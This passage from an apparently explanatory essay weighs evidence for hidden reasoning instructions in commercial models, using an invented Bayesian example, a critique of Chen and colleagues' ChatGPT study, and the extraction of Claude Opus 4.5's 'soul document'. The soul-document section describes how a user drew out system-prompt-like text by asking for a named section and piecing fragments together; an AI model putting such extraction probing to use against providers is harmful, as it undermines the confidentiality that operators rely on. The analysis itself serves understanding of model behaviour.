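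Training alone can produce all of these signs except an input-token surplus, because a learned habit adds no tokens to the input. If the surplus appears on the same day as the step-by-step reasoning and disappears with it, the evidence for a hidden instruction is much stronger, because few other changes would affect both.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change an outsider's opinion. Suppose there are 1,000 commercial services whose models reason without the user asking, and that 300 of them add an instruction to reason while the other 700 don't. All the figures here are invented.

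The outsider finds a constant surplus of 25 input tokens. Suppose that this happens at 60% of the services with an instruction, because the others leave their own text out of the count. It also happens at 15% of the services without one, because of other hidden text or an unfamiliar template. That makes 180 services with an instruction and 105 without, so

P(instruction | surplus) = 180 ÷ (180 + 105) ≈ 63%

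The surplus roughly doubles the probability of a hidden instruction, from 30% to 63%. If there had been no surplus, the remaining services would be 120 with an instruction and 595 without, so the probability would have fallen to about 17%.

Next, the outsider tells the model not to show its working, and it stops. Suppose that 75% of models with a hidden instruction would stop, as would 80% of those without one. The counts become 135 and 84, and the probability of a hidden instruction falls only from 63% to 62%, because stopping is almost equally likely under both explanations.

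This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent within each group. Measuring the same surplus again the next day would not justify multiplying by the same figures again, because the original cause would still be present.

The result also depends on the share of services that add an instruction, and nobody has surveyed providers to find it. If only 100 of the 1,000 services added one, the same surplus would raise the probability to 31%.

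Even if a service is confirmed to have an instruction, its model might write the steps without it. Suppose 90% of the models would, as the open-weight results suggest many would. Of the 285 services with a surplus, 180 have an instruction, but only 18, or about 6% of the 285, need it to get the steps. An outsider could therefore be fairly confident both that a service asks its model to reason and that the model would reason without being asked.

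### Did ChatGPT memorise an instruction?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues hypothesised that ChatGPT answers arithmetic questions step by step because it was trained on the instruction to do so. In their account, its training data paired arithmetic questions with a request for steps so often that it "autonomously generates the reasoning step" when it recognises arithmetic. They are inconsistent about when this happened. In the abstract, they place it in the stage where OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions, but in a later passage they place it in pre-training.

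Their main evidence is that ChatGPT wrote out steps without being asked for arithmetic, but not for some other tasks that needed them. If a hidden instruction told it to reason about everything, we would expect steps on those tasks too. They also cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which says that the model's training included data from GSM8K and MATH, and they conjecture that ChatGPT had seen some of the same material.

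The mechanism is plausible, because a model can learn to attach an instruction to a type of question without anyone intending it. Snell and colleagues produced something like this by accident when they trained a model to do different tasks for different code numbers. When each number always came with its own kind of text, the model partly learned to rely on the text instead of the number. Given the wrong number, it still did the task that matched the text 61% of the time. When the researchers mixed the kinds of text in training, this fell to 16%.

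But a narrower hidden instruction, such as "show your working in mathematics", could also explain the task differences, as could a general one that ChatGPT followed unevenly. Chen and colleagues saw only questions and replies, so they couldn't rule out either possibility.

Training could also have produced the habit of reasoning step by step, even if the model never memorised an instruction to do so. GSM8K's training questions come with worked solutions, and a model trained on them will learn to write similar ones. Reinforcement learning can have the same result, as Zhu and colleagues found when they rewarded only correct answers. ChatGPT's training may have contained many worked sums and few worked examples of joining letters.

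Chen and colleagues also suggest using this pattern to check whether a particular dataset was in a model's training. That would be risky, because when a request for steps brings no improvement, the model may already be writing them, or steps may not help with that kind of question. On one set of commonsense questions, the request lowered the scores of both ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which didn't write steps unprompted. Chen and colleagues' results make some form of training the best explanation for ChatGPT's behaviour, but only OpenAI's training data could show whether it included that instruction.

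### Claude's "soul document"

Outsiders have recovered instruction-like text from a model's training at least once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, Richard Weiss, who often tries to extract system prompts, asked the model for its own. The reply listed a section called "soul_overview". When Weiss asked for that section, the model produced about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values Claude should have.

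Weiss had seen Claude models make up parts of their system prompts before and at first suspected the same here. Weiss took the reply more seriously after regenerating it ten times and finding only one difference, a missing parenthesis, as quoted in Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025). Other users then got passages with identical wording, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*.

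The repetitions are strong evidence that the model was not making the text up. They don't show where the text was stored, because a model copying from a hidden system prompt would repeat itself at least as reliably. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that Weiss nevertheless concluded the text was "compressed" into the model's weights (its parameters) and not added while it was running. Weiss had first found the text in fragments and used several copies of Claude to piece it together. That fits recall from training better than copying, since a model with the document in its prompt should have been able to reproduce it all at once.

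The length of a 14,000-token document also suggests that it was not in the model's input. Processing it would use Anthropic's computing time on every request, and the usage record would show far more input tokens than the visible text accounts for, unless the company left the document out of the count. It would also have been several times as long as the system prompt that Anthropic published for the model.

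Willison had not reported the find because nobody had confirmed it. At the start of December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who was first author on the 2021 context distillation paper, wrote that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts). She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful".

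In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution. Willison, in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times that of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt, and states that the text Weiss recovered was not part of that prompt. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude itself uses it to write training material, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, replies that follow it, and rankings of possible replies.

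Training on replies that follow a document resembles context distillation, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it removes the document from the input during training. Anthropic also describes data that helps Claude "learn and understand the constitution". Such data would better explain why the model could recite the constitution, because distillation on ordinary replies teaches a model to act on a text but gives it little practice in repeating the words.

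The case weakens extracted text as evidence for hidden instructions. Even when text reads like a system prompt and many users extract it in the same words, the model may have learned it in training rather than received it in the input. The date in GPT-5's reported message can't have come from training, but the extracted wording alone doesn't rule out training as the source of the lines about verbosity.

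A failed attempt to extract a hidden instruction doesn't settle the question either. A provider could have trained the model on replies produced under the instruction "show your working", but left the instruction out of the training data. The model could then write out steps for every arithmetic word problem without having an instruction to reveal.
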